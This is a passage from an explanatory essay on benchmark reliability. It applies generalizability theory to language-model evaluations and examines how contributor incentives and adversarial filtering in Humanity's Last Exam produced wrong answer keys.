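In collaborative benchmarks, the contributor is another source of variance, because tasks by the same author tend to be alike. NCME describes a close parallel in a fourth-grade map-reading test with 26 questions about four passages. A child who finds one passage confusing may get all of its questions wrong.

Statisticians say that the questions are nested within passages. In the same way, each task in a collaborative benchmark belongs to one contributor, and a score has these parts:

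X = μ + ν(m) + ν(c) + ν(t:c) + ν(mc) + ν(mt:c)

The colon means "nested within". The contributor effect, ν(c), reflects that some people write harder tasks than others, and ν(t:c) reflects differences in difficulty among one person's tasks. Neither affects the ranking of models that all attempt the same collection. The model-by-contributor effect, ν(mc), does affect the ranking. It is large if each contributor's tasks tend to suit certain models, as when one contributor writes long instructions and some models handle long prompts better than others. Everything else that can change the ranking goes into the residual, ν(mt:c).

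If each of n(c) contributors writes the same number of tasks, and there are n(t) tasks in all, the error variance for ranking is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mc)/n(c) + σ²(mt:c)/n(t)

In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the variance between models is 0.010, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model-by-contributor variance is also 0.010, and the residual variance is 0.090. The collection always has 200 tasks, and only the number of people who wrote them changes.

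| Contributors | Tasks per contributor | Generalizability coefficient | Coefficient if the analyst ignores authorship | Smallest detectable difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 9 points |
| 5 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 14 points |
| 1 | 200 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 28 points |

The last column is 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), the gap at which two models differ by more than chance would usually produce.

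If an analyst treats the 200 tasks as unrelated, the coefficient rises slightly as the collection gets worse by drawing on fewer contributors. When there are few contributors, a model that suits one contributor's style does well on a large block of tasks, and this consistency looks like general ability. A high alpha alone therefore doesn't rule out this problem in a collaborative benchmark.

More tasks from the same contributors help only a little. With five contributors, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.010/(0.010 + 0.002), or 0.83, however many tasks they write. Ten contributors who write 20 tasks each would reach 0.87. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. With a single judge, adding items cannot average out that judge's leanings toward particular systems.

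The formula also assumes that every contributor writes the same number of tasks, which rarely happens in open calls. If ten people write 200 tasks, but one writes half of them and the others split the rest evenly, the model-by-contributor error is as large as it would be with about 3.6 equal contributors. A published list of authors doesn't show how the tasks were divided, so a benchmark's users need to know who wrote which task.

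The bottom row of the table illustrates what *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls "the problem of one". If a study includes only one condition of a facet, here a single contributor, the data cannot show how much that condition matters. The model-by-contributor variance is absorbed into the model variance and inflates the coefficient, in this case from 0.49 to 0.98. Brennan stresses that neither a larger sample nor repeating the study fixes this. Ten research teams could each test models on tasks from a different single contributor and all report the same inflated 0.98.

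The top row has a milder version of the problem. Its coefficient is correct, but because nobody wrote more than one task, a G study cannot separate the effect of the contributor from the effect of the task. To forecast what would happen if they asked 20 people for ten tasks each, the organizers would need at least some contributors to write several tasks.

### Assumptions that language models strain

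The mathematics treats both the tasks and the models as random draws from very large populations. Brennan concedes that this is "seldom if ever literally true" but considers it a useful idealization. The previous section dealt with the tasks. One difficulty with the models is that there may be few of them. A school assessment can include thousands of students, while an AI study may compare five or ten models.

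With five models, the estimate of model variance rests on four independent comparisons. Even if universe scores follow a bell curve and the test measures them perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from about a third of the estimate to about eight times it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), for example, compared five models on four benchmarks, each run with four kinds of surrounding software. It obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the average score could be anywhere from nearly worthless to very reliable.

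The error variance can usually be estimated more precisely than the variance among systems, because every combination of model and task contributes to it. Anand estimated the smallest detectable difference to within about 7%, while the interval for the variance among systems was more than 100% of the estimate. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result and reports the coefficient only as a range. The same choice makes sense for most studies with few models.

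Models are also related by descent. Developers often train several versions from the same base model, and thirty such versions plus ten unrelated models are not forty independent draws. Related models are likely to fail on the same odd tasks, so their model-by-task effects are correlated. An analysis that ignores this correlation will overstate the error in comparing two related models, because their shared failures cancel out, and understate the error in comparing two unrelated ones. *AI Cartography* (2026) partly addresses this by treating a model's architecture and generation as a separate source of variance.

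The theory requires only that effects be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. Brennan points out that it doesn't require normal distributions either. But a single error figure can be misleading for the best models. On an item scored right or wrong, a model with probability P of success has a chance variance of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and less than 0.05 at P = 0.95. An average error figure therefore overstates how much chance variation between attempts affects a very strong model. But the differences between such models shrink too, and Stanford AIMS Lab shows that reliability falls sharply as models approach the top of the scale.

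Finally, a D study assumes that the components will stay the same. Suppose that the organizers in the invented example settle on 20 contributors because the projected coefficient is 0.91. A year later, people use the benchmark to compare only the leading models, whose universe scores have a variance of 0.002 instead of 0.010. If nothing else has changed, the coefficient is now 0.68. Anand found this kind of shrinkage when looking only at ten current leading models, where differences among systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of items. The model-by-contributor component can also change, for instance if developers train new models on material that resembles some contributors' tasks. Organizers who want to rely on a D study should repeat the G study with each new generation of models, or at least recalculate the components from the models that people want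 to compare.

### Errors that do not average out

All the error in these formulas is random. It varies between tasks, contributors and attempts, and shrinks as testers average over more of them. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which Stanford AIMS Lab compares to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so that its readings are consistent but wrong.

A bias that affects every model equally ends up in the grand mean. If the rule in the earlier example, which admitted only machine-gradable tasks, raised every model's score by 10 points, the models' ranking would still be right, but every claim about their level would be wrong. The dependability coefficient would not reflect this error, because it accounts for the chance that a random draw of tasks was too easy, but not for a rule that excludes all the harder ones.

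A bias that favors some models is worse, because it counts as a real difference between them. Suppose half the models in the invented example with five contributors had seen the answers during training and gained 20 points on every task, regardless of their ability. This would add 0.010 to the model variance and raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.80 to 0.89, making the benchmark look more reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly warns that a benchmark with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 could be reliably measuring which models have seen the test.

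Testers can sometimes expose a bias by varying a condition they had kept constant. Some benchmarks use a language model to pick the better of two answers, and this judge may favor whichever it sees first. The bias is invisible if testers always present the answers in the same order, but running each comparison in both orders reveals it, because a biased judge gives conflicting verdicts. Averaging the two results then cancels much of the effect. Order is now a facet whose variance the testers can estimate.

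Brennan suggests a similar remedy for the problem of one, which is to run a small additional G study that crosses the test-takers with at least two conditions of the hidden facet. For example, if a benchmark's organizers have run every model with the same harness, they could rerun a few dozen tasks with another harness and see whether the models' ranking changes. But this works only for conditions that testers can vary, and they cannot rerun a collection with the tasks that nobody submitted.

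## What variance studies of language-model benchmarks have found

Three studies from 2026 applied these methods to real benchmark scores. Their findings differ on how much a ranking of models depends on the choice of tests, mostly because they covered different tests. None measures the effect of who wrote the tasks.

### Six benchmarks and 4,281 models

The largest study, *AI Cartography*, uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 4,281 freely available models have scores on six benchmarks. One is BIG-bench Hard. The others test following checkable instructions (IFEval), hard school mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and reasoning that combines several pieces of information (MuSR). The study treats each model's score on each benchmark as one observation and divides the variance like this:

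| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | Some benchmarks are harder than others |
| Contributor | 9% | The account that submitted the model |
| Architecture | 4% | The design and generation of the underlying model |
| Deployment | 2% | How developers tuned and packaged the model, for example for chat |
| Interactions | 27% | Combinations of the sources above |
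| Residual | 15% | Everything else |

Here, unlike earlier, "contributor" means an account on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the models, combined with records of whether the models are still available. The 9% is therefore not evidence about the people who wrote the tasks. It probably reflects differences in training data, tuning methods and computing power, although the study can't establish the cause.

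Models answered 49% of BIG-bench Hard items correctly on average and only 12% of the mathematics items. Such differences in difficulty don't affect the ranking, and removing them leaves 57% of the variance. Of that, 27 points come from differences between models that persist across benchmarks, 15 from interactions with the benchmark, and 15 from the residual. If the interactions and the residual both count as ranking error, the generalizability coefficient is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.30), or about 0.48, for a single benchmark, and about 0.85 for the average of all six. These coefficients may be too low, because the residual also contains some lasting differences between models with the same labels, such as two sizes of one model.

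Six benchmarks are also too few to estimate the benchmark share precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 25% to 79%. The intervals for contributor (3% to 13%) and architecture (2% to 10%) overlap, although contributor still had the larger share when the researchers used coarser or finer categories.

### A general factor, and little else in BIG-bench Hard

A model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others. To find out what structure lies behind this, *AI Cartography* compares six statistical descriptions of how the items correlate, refitting them on hundreds of random samples of items. It settles on a bifactor model, in which the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

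P(correct) = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

g is the model's general ability, which affects every item on every benchmark, and sₖ is an ability specific to benchmark k. The item's difficulty is b, the two a's measure how strongly the item depends on each ability, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The specific abilities are defined to be uncorrelated with g, so they account only for differences in performance that g does not explain.

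General ability rises steeply with model size, with a slope of 1.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro rises more slowly, with a slope of 0.52. Neither size, with a slope of −0.05, nor any tuning method in the data has a clear effect on the ability specific to BIG-bench Hard. Larger models still score higher on BIG-bench Hard because of the same general ability that raises their scores on other benchmarks.

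The paper interprets this as a sign that extra size brings diminishing returns in complex reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because any reasoning skill that also helps with mathematics and science questions counts toward g. The specific factor contains only what the BIG-bench Hard tasks share with one another but not with other tasks. Evaluating Boolean expressions and spotting humorous edits to band names probably have very little of that kind in common, so a simpler explanation is that there is no separate "BIG-bench Hard ability".

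Poor measurement could also hide a small trend in BIG-bench Hard, whose specific factor had a median reliability of only 0.25 on the samples of items used. But the analysis would probably have detected a trend similar to MMLU-Pro's, which was visible even though the reliability there was only 0.29.

The general factor calls for some caution because bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human test data, and the paper notes that nobody has checked whether they do so with language models. The benchmark labels also explain less than one might expect. When the researchers randomly shuffled items between benchmarks, a fit index on which 1 is perfect fell only from about 0.84 to 0.80. Some pairs of items remained correlated under every structure they tried.

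Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found that items can group together simply because they have the same correct answer. They analysed 1,348 models from the same leaderboard on 5,761 BIG-bench Hard items, using a method that places models and items on a map. The closer a model is to an item, the better it does on that item than its overall ability and the item's difficulty would predict. In the Navigation task, the items formed two clusters, one containing the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose answer is "Yes".

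Such patterns can come from the scoring method. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that items with the same answer clustered more strongly when the scoring compared the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D than when it compared the full text of the options. On the leaderboard, two models differed by only 14 correct answers, but removing the estimated effect of answer categories moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because "Yes" and "No" items may also differ in content. Still, the shift in rankings shows that a model-by-item interaction can reflect a preference for certain answers rather than skill.

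### Trends with size and the top of the ranking

BIG-bench's organizers hoped to forecast the performance of later models from the curve of score against model size, which works only if the curve is similar across settings. *AI Cartography* tests this by letting the slope vary with the benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment. It measures reliability as the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. On raw scores, the reliability is 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes is 94% of the average slope. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about one in seven is negative, meaning that larger models score lower. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variation in slopes, more than any other source.

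The general factor has a reliability of 0.97. The paper warns that the two figures are not directly interchangeable, because the 0.97 describes how steady the slope is across samples of items and groups of contributors. Part of the improvement also comes from how a general factor is defined, because it leaves out whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, which was the largest source of variation in the raw slopes. The 0.97 therefore supports the claim that larger models are better in general, but it does not help forecast performance on a particular task.

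The researchers also re-ranked the models by general ability instead of average score. The two rankings correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the original top 1% stayed in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

The paper attributes the disagreement between the two rankings to noise in the leaderboard, and there is probably a lot of noise at the top, where models tuned to these six benchmarks end up. But the new ranking is not known to be correct, so it cannot show how accurate the old one is. Its estimates of general ability use each model's size and contributor as well as its answers, which may lower the estimate for a small model with surprisingly good scores. The comparison does show that two reasonable ways of summarizing the same answers can produce almost completely different lists of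 the very best models.

### Error that more data does not remove

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* examines the choices that testers make when they run a benchmark. The facets it studies are the items, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), the model that answers or grades, and repeated attempts.

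The paper treats items, prompt wordings and attempts as random draws, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. It treats the grading model, the temperature and the scoring method as deliberate choices, and more data doesn't reduce the error they introduce. Testers can only average over several options or report how much the score depends on the choice.

In the paper's safety example, three language models judged 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give harmful answers. Differences in the judges' average strictness made up 44% of the error variance in the overall safety score. Disagreements about particular responses added 17%, and the judges' differing reactions to the prompt wording added 12%. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times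 the cost. A far larger design at 120 times the cost would cut it by only another 5%.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has an answer key and so needs no judge. Differences between its items made up 80% of the error variance, and prompt wording only 2.7%. The prompt figure excludes a fifth wording that the researcher tried, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer, and scoring those as wrong would have raised the share for prompts to 70%. Leaving that wording out was reasonable because it changed the task, but any claim that prompts hardly matter applies only to the prompts a researcher considered acceptable.

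More data can make a reported margin of error more misleading. The paper simulated this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time, less often than with 100, because the intervals had narrowed around the average for that one judge and prompt.

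The most relevant result for collaborative benchmarks concerns Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published margins of error include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those margins distinguish four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. *Hidden Measurement Error* used 22,198 runs of 17 models to recalculate the margins so that they also include the variation expected from using other tasks and harnesses. None of the 16 pairs remained distinguishable. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points because particular models suited particular harnesses. For this reason alone, two equally good models tested on a single harness could easily differ by nearly 10 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.5).

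Much of the judge error in the safety example is strictness toward every model alike, which doesn't change rankings. Favoritism toward particular models does change them, but the paper doesn't estimate it separately. Anand estimates it for judges who marked each answer from 0 to 5. It limited the generalizability coefficient for a single judge on the benchmark MT-Bench to 0.80, even with the choice restricted to current judges, and adding items could not raise that limit. Asking judges instead to pick the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders, raised it to 0.986 in a test of 11 systems.

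### Understanding tests and reasoning tests

The strongest evidence against relying on one ranking comes from *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 15 benchmarks that together cover 63 languages. It analysed the nine language-understanding benchmarks and the six reasoning benchmarks separately. On the understanding benchmarks, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variance and the model-by-benchmark interaction for 14%. On the reasoning benchmarks, differences between models accounted for only 13% and the interaction for 46%. A model's average reasoning score typically differed from the overall average by about 6 points, while its score on a particular reasoning benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its average would predict.

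These shares leave out differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which *AI Cartography* counts in its total. Removing them there too makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Tests | Lasting differences between models | Model by benchmark | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leaderboard benchmarks (*AI Cartography*) | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Nine understanding benchmarks (Uppadhyay and colleagues) | 67% | 14% | 20% |
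| Six reasoning benchmarks (Uppadhyay and colleagues) | 13% | 46% | 41% |

*Hidden Measurement Error* has no row in the table because its percentages are shares of the error in an average score, calculated after dividing each component by the number of items, prompts or judges. Its 44% for judges is therefore not directly comparable with the 46% for the reasoning interaction.

In a D study that assumes the interaction is the only source of error, two understanding benchmarks are enough for a generalizability coefficient of about 0.9, while reasoning would need 33. The six reasoning benchmarks in the study give only about 0.6.

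Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that mathematics, commonsense and working out what a pronoun refers to are "genuinely different capabilities", and that a single multilingual reasoning score is misleading. The warning against a single score is sound, but differences in capability may not explain all of the interaction. Models wrote out a solution in the two mathematics benchmarks, while in the other four the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers. A model that performs poorly in one of these formats would add to the interaction even if it reasoned equally well on all six benchmarks.

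Another reason the figure for understanding is high is that five of the nine benchmarks are versions of MMLU, in different translations, scripts or degrees of difficulty. Models naturally rank in much the same order on all five. This is the narrowing that Brennan warned about, and it makes "understanding" look more like a single ability than a more varied set of tests might.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also found a strong interaction between model and benchmark, which made up about 59% of the random variance across four safety benchmarks. Without the benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the estimated generalizability coefficient was 0.58, but its interval ran from 0.00 to 0.87.

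### When one ranking is enough

A single ranking is defensible when differences between models are large compared with the interaction divided by the number of tasks. The six-benchmark averages on the Open LLM Leaderboard meet this condition for the field as a whole, because the models range from very weak to strong, but not for the top 43. The average is good enough for discarding the weaker half of 4,000 models, but anyone choosing between two of the best needs to see on which benchmarks they differ.

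Luo and colleagues report that two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-bench Hard, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in order, and Smaug at deducing the order of three objects. Which model is better depends on the work a user has in mind, and measuring the average more precisely would not settle it.

An alternative to a single average is a profile, which gives a separate score for each kind of task. Each of these scores rests on fewer items than the average, so it is usually less reliable. In *AI Cartography*, the general factor had a median reliability of 0.85, while the specific factors ranged from 0.25 for BIG-bench Hard to 0.68 for IFEval. These values come from small samples of items and would be higher for whole benchmarks. They still suggest that a profile is informative for a focused test such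 as IFEval, and that a model's apparent strength on BIG-bench Hard, beyond its general ability, may be mostly noise.

Profiles can also make artifacts look like strengths. Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of the 250 Ruin Names items right, yet one was about 30 points better when the correct answer was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. In a profile with finer divisions, this would look like a difference in humor. Before treating a gap as a difference in skill, a tester should check that it remains when the options are reordered or the scoring method is changed.

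All of this evidence is limited in what it can show about today's leading models. *AI Cartography* and Luo and colleagues use data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which predates those models and covered only freely available ones. Uppadhyay and colleagues also studied only freely available models, from four developers, and their sample of seven is too small to estimate the variance between models precisely. *Hidden Measurement Error* includes only a few commercial models and tests them only in English.

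Gaps in the data limit how well the studies can separate the causes of score differences. *AI Cartography* has 878 contributor categories, 119 architectures and 61 kinds of deployment, or over six million possible combinations, but only 4,281 models. If one account uploads only chat versions of one architecture, it is impossible to tell whether the account, the architecture or the kind of deployment explains a high score. The paper therefore treats its estimates for complex interactions as descriptive. Uppadhyay and colleagues have only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so they cannot distinguish one model's specific weakness on, say, a Tamil mathematics benchmark from chance.

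### Who wrote the task

No published study appears to estimate how much of the variance in a current language-model benchmark comes from who wrote the tasks, so the previous section's example used an invented value for the model-by-contributor variance.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three language datasets for which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when their training data included a code for the worker who wrote each example. The models could also learn to recognize the most productive workers from their writing, and they often did worse on examples by workers absent from the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test sets.

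These results show that authors can leave a detectable mark on their items, and that some models perform better when they can use it. They don't establish how large the effect is in collaborative benchmarks. The models tested were trained directly on each worker's examples, which ought to make the effect larger than it would be for a general-purpose model that hasn't seen an author's style before. But an author of a BIG-bench task chooses the subject, format and scoring rule as well as the wording, and so has more ways to favor one model over another.

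The analysis would be straightforward because it needs only a table of results by model and item, with a code for each item's author. Public data usually lack this code. For Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues), a public table covers 19 systems and 1,792 questions but lists no authors, and only 39% of its cells contain a result. The organizers credited and paid contributors, so they presumably know who wrote each question. They could publish anonymous author codes without revealing any questions, and researchers could then estimate the author variance component from contributors who wrote several questions.

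## How rewards and filters shape the questions people submit

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote questions for credit and money, and both influenced what they submitted. The Center for AI Safety published its call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, in September 2024. It offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with at least one accepted question, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

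### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Before contributors could submit a question, the organizers' website tested it on several leading models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview, which attempted only questions without images. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

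Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, scoring it and suggesting improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organizers and reviewers chose the final questions from these in a second round. According to Scale AI, the first public release had 3,000 questions, and later cuts reduced it to 2,500. The organizers also kept a private set to check whether models were doing better on the public questions only because they had seen them.

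Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they did not need to verify a question's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. In five minutes, a specialist can see that a question about hummingbird tendons is clear and has one short answer, but often cannot tell whether the answer is right. The organizers relied partly on the public to find mistakes after release, through a "bug bounty" for error reports. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

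The prize pool comes to about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. This is poor pay for a specialist's time, so co-authorship was probably the bigger attraction for most contributors. Listing co-authors by number of accepted questions also encouraged people to submit many, so a few contributors are more likely to account for a large share of the exam.

### What the rules reward

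To succeed, a contributor had to write a question that these particular models got wrong and that had a short answer a grader could check. A question could meet both conditions without testing expert knowledge, though the organizers plainly hoped that questions meeting them would test it.

Contributors could see the models' answers and try again. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, however it is worded. If a contributor tries five wordings, the chance that the model fails at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Passing the real threshold by luck was harder, because several models had to fail the same version. But the 70,000 attempts presumably include many rewordings, and some questions must have passed because the models happened to fail that time. o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam even though it had failed most of those questions at submission. The organizers warn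 that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The organizers asked contributors to avoid trick questions, but such questions are an easy way to stump a model. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, criticized a question that asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that this is trivia, that oganesson would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would have been marked wrong, making the question look difficult.

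Because answers had to be short, contributors could not submit questions that were open-ended or called for a proof or an interpretation. A historian could ask for the date of a treaty but not for a judgment about why it failed. The difficulty rule also excluded many questions that would have distinguished between models. If five of the six models failed an exact-answer question and the sixth solved it, the contributor had to change the question or abandon it.

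### Why the filter concentrates errors

Adversarial filtering keeps only the questions that a chosen set of current models gets wrong. If a question's answer key is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer as a failure, and the question passes the filter. The filter therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong key but removes most sound questions.

In an invented example, contributors submit 10,000 questions, and 5% of them, or 500, have wrong answer keys. The models fail 98% of the questions with wrong keys and 15% of the sound ones. A filter that keeps only the questions the models fail would therefore keep 490 with wrong keys and 1,425 sound ones, so about 26% of the kept questions have wrong keys. Overall, 19% of the submissions pass, close to the real rate of 13,000 in 70,000.

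In general, if a share e of the submissions have wrong keys, and the models fail a share w of those and a share s of the sound ones, then

share of survivors with wrong keys = ew / [ew + (1 − e)s]

The result depends heavily on s, which falls as models improve. With e at 5% and w at 98%, it changes like this:

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|
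| 50% | 9% |
| 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. Against very strong models, even a conscientious group would end up with mostly wrong answer keys unless someone checked the answers afterwards. The check would have to be thorough. If reviewers in the original example caught half of the wrong keys and rejected no sound questions, 15% of the remaining questions would still be wrong. To bring that down to 5%, the error rate among the submissions, they would have to catch about 85% of the wrong keys.

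All of this can happen without dishonesty. When every model's answer differs from the contributor's, the contributor might take that as a sign that their own is wrong, but it counts as success under the submission rules.

### The models used as the filter

Adversarial filtering also lowers the scores of the models used as filters relative to equally good models that aren't. For example, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) tested several models on 100 research-level mathematics questions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, including 87 that both solved. If the organizers had kept only the nine questions that Astra failed, Astra would have scored 0% and Sol Pro, which solved four of them, would have scored 44%. Filtering with Sol Pro instead would have reversed the two scores.

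This filtering makes it hard to measure progress from the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the filter models, scored 4.6%, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. Some of that gain is real, but some of it arises because the organizers removed questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered correctly and didn't do the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The filter's artificial effect on scores may be fairly small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also in the filter, scored 4.1%, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 7.8%. If the newer model was at least as capable, being outside the filter raised its score by at most about 4 points. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and o1 scored 8.0% on the whole exam, a difference well within the margin of error. However, these comparisons probably understate the effect, because the filter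 also lowers the scores of models outside it that fail many of the same questions as the models in it. A better test would be to run old and new models on new, unfiltered questions.

### How many of the answers are wrong

FutureHouse reported errors in the exam in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, it used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions against published research. It found evidence that conflicted with the answers to 29% of the text-only ones, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to stump models and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

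For their own audits, the organizers hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. Auditors and question authors then discussed any apparent errors until they agreed. From this, the organizers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public answers. After the FutureHouse audit, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated a disputed share of about 18%.

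*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as they stood, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Two groups of experts worked on repairs independently, and a third decided on the final version.

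| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Organizers | Sample from all subjects | A dispute remains after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | A dispute remains after several reviews | 18% |
| Organizers, stricter count | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one reviewer disagrees | 25% |
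| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any flaw or unresolved doubt | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

Much of the gap between FutureHouse's estimate and the organizers' comes from how each treated disputed answers. The organizers let contributors defend their answers and sought several opinions. When they counted every question that even one reviewer disputed, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range. They argue that several reviews are necessary because one reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and because some answers come from a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience.

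The point about old papers is good, but the one about laboratory experience is weaker because, under the call's own terms, other experts in the field should accept the answers. If those experts can't check an answer, a model's failure to give it is poor evidence that the model lacks expert knowledge.

*HLE-Verified* reports larger figures mainly because its experts had to confirm each question before counting it as valid. "Uncertain" means only that they could not settle whether a question was valid. The repairs covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful humanities questions mostly stayed uncertain. Many repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The figures therefore do not show that 73% of the exam is wrong.

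The test results allow a better comparison. On the text-only questions, models typically gained 7 to 10 percentage points with the new version, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. On the subset whose wording or answer the team had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on that subset and 10 on the full set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38 of the set, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a change that could affect scores, although some of these changes only fixed notation. (The match with the invented 26% is a coincidence.)

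These results also support the argument about filtering. All seven models scored higher on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the corrected questions and 29% overall. We would expect this if many of the corrected questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard. One of Zhai and colleagues' examples asks about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences in how the hardware computes. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which follows from the method's formula.

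The gains may also have come from the experts leaning toward answers that models tend to give, since models helped to check the answers and suggest repairs. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was typical of the models tested.

After the corrections, the seven models ranked in the same order as before, except that two that had been tied now had slightly different scores. Errors in the answer key had lowered every score by a roughly similar amount, so the original exam was much better evidence of which model was ahead than of how much any of them knew.

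### Other ways to recruit and screen

BIG-bench also rewarded contributors with co-authorship. They submitted tasks on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could read the reviewers' comments. The organizers wanted tasks that were too hard for current models, but they did not require models to fail every question. If a task of several hundred questions had a few wrong answer keys, those questions would therefore have remained a small share of the task. Keeping only the questions that models failed could have raised that share to a quarter. Without such a filter, the tasks varied widely in difficulty, and on some of them the best model had already beaten the average human rater.

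The Leipzig mathematics benchmark used a milder filter. Between April and mid-May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote the questions, and 35 of them met for a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. They received no payment for their questions, though the institute covered travel and accommodation for outside participants. Five models attempted each question, which could go forward if at most three answered correctly. In the end, 59 of the 100 questions were solved by at least one of the five models. Under the rule for exact answers in Humanity's Last Exam, only the other 41 would have qualified, and GPT-5.5 would have started with a score of 0 instead of 44.

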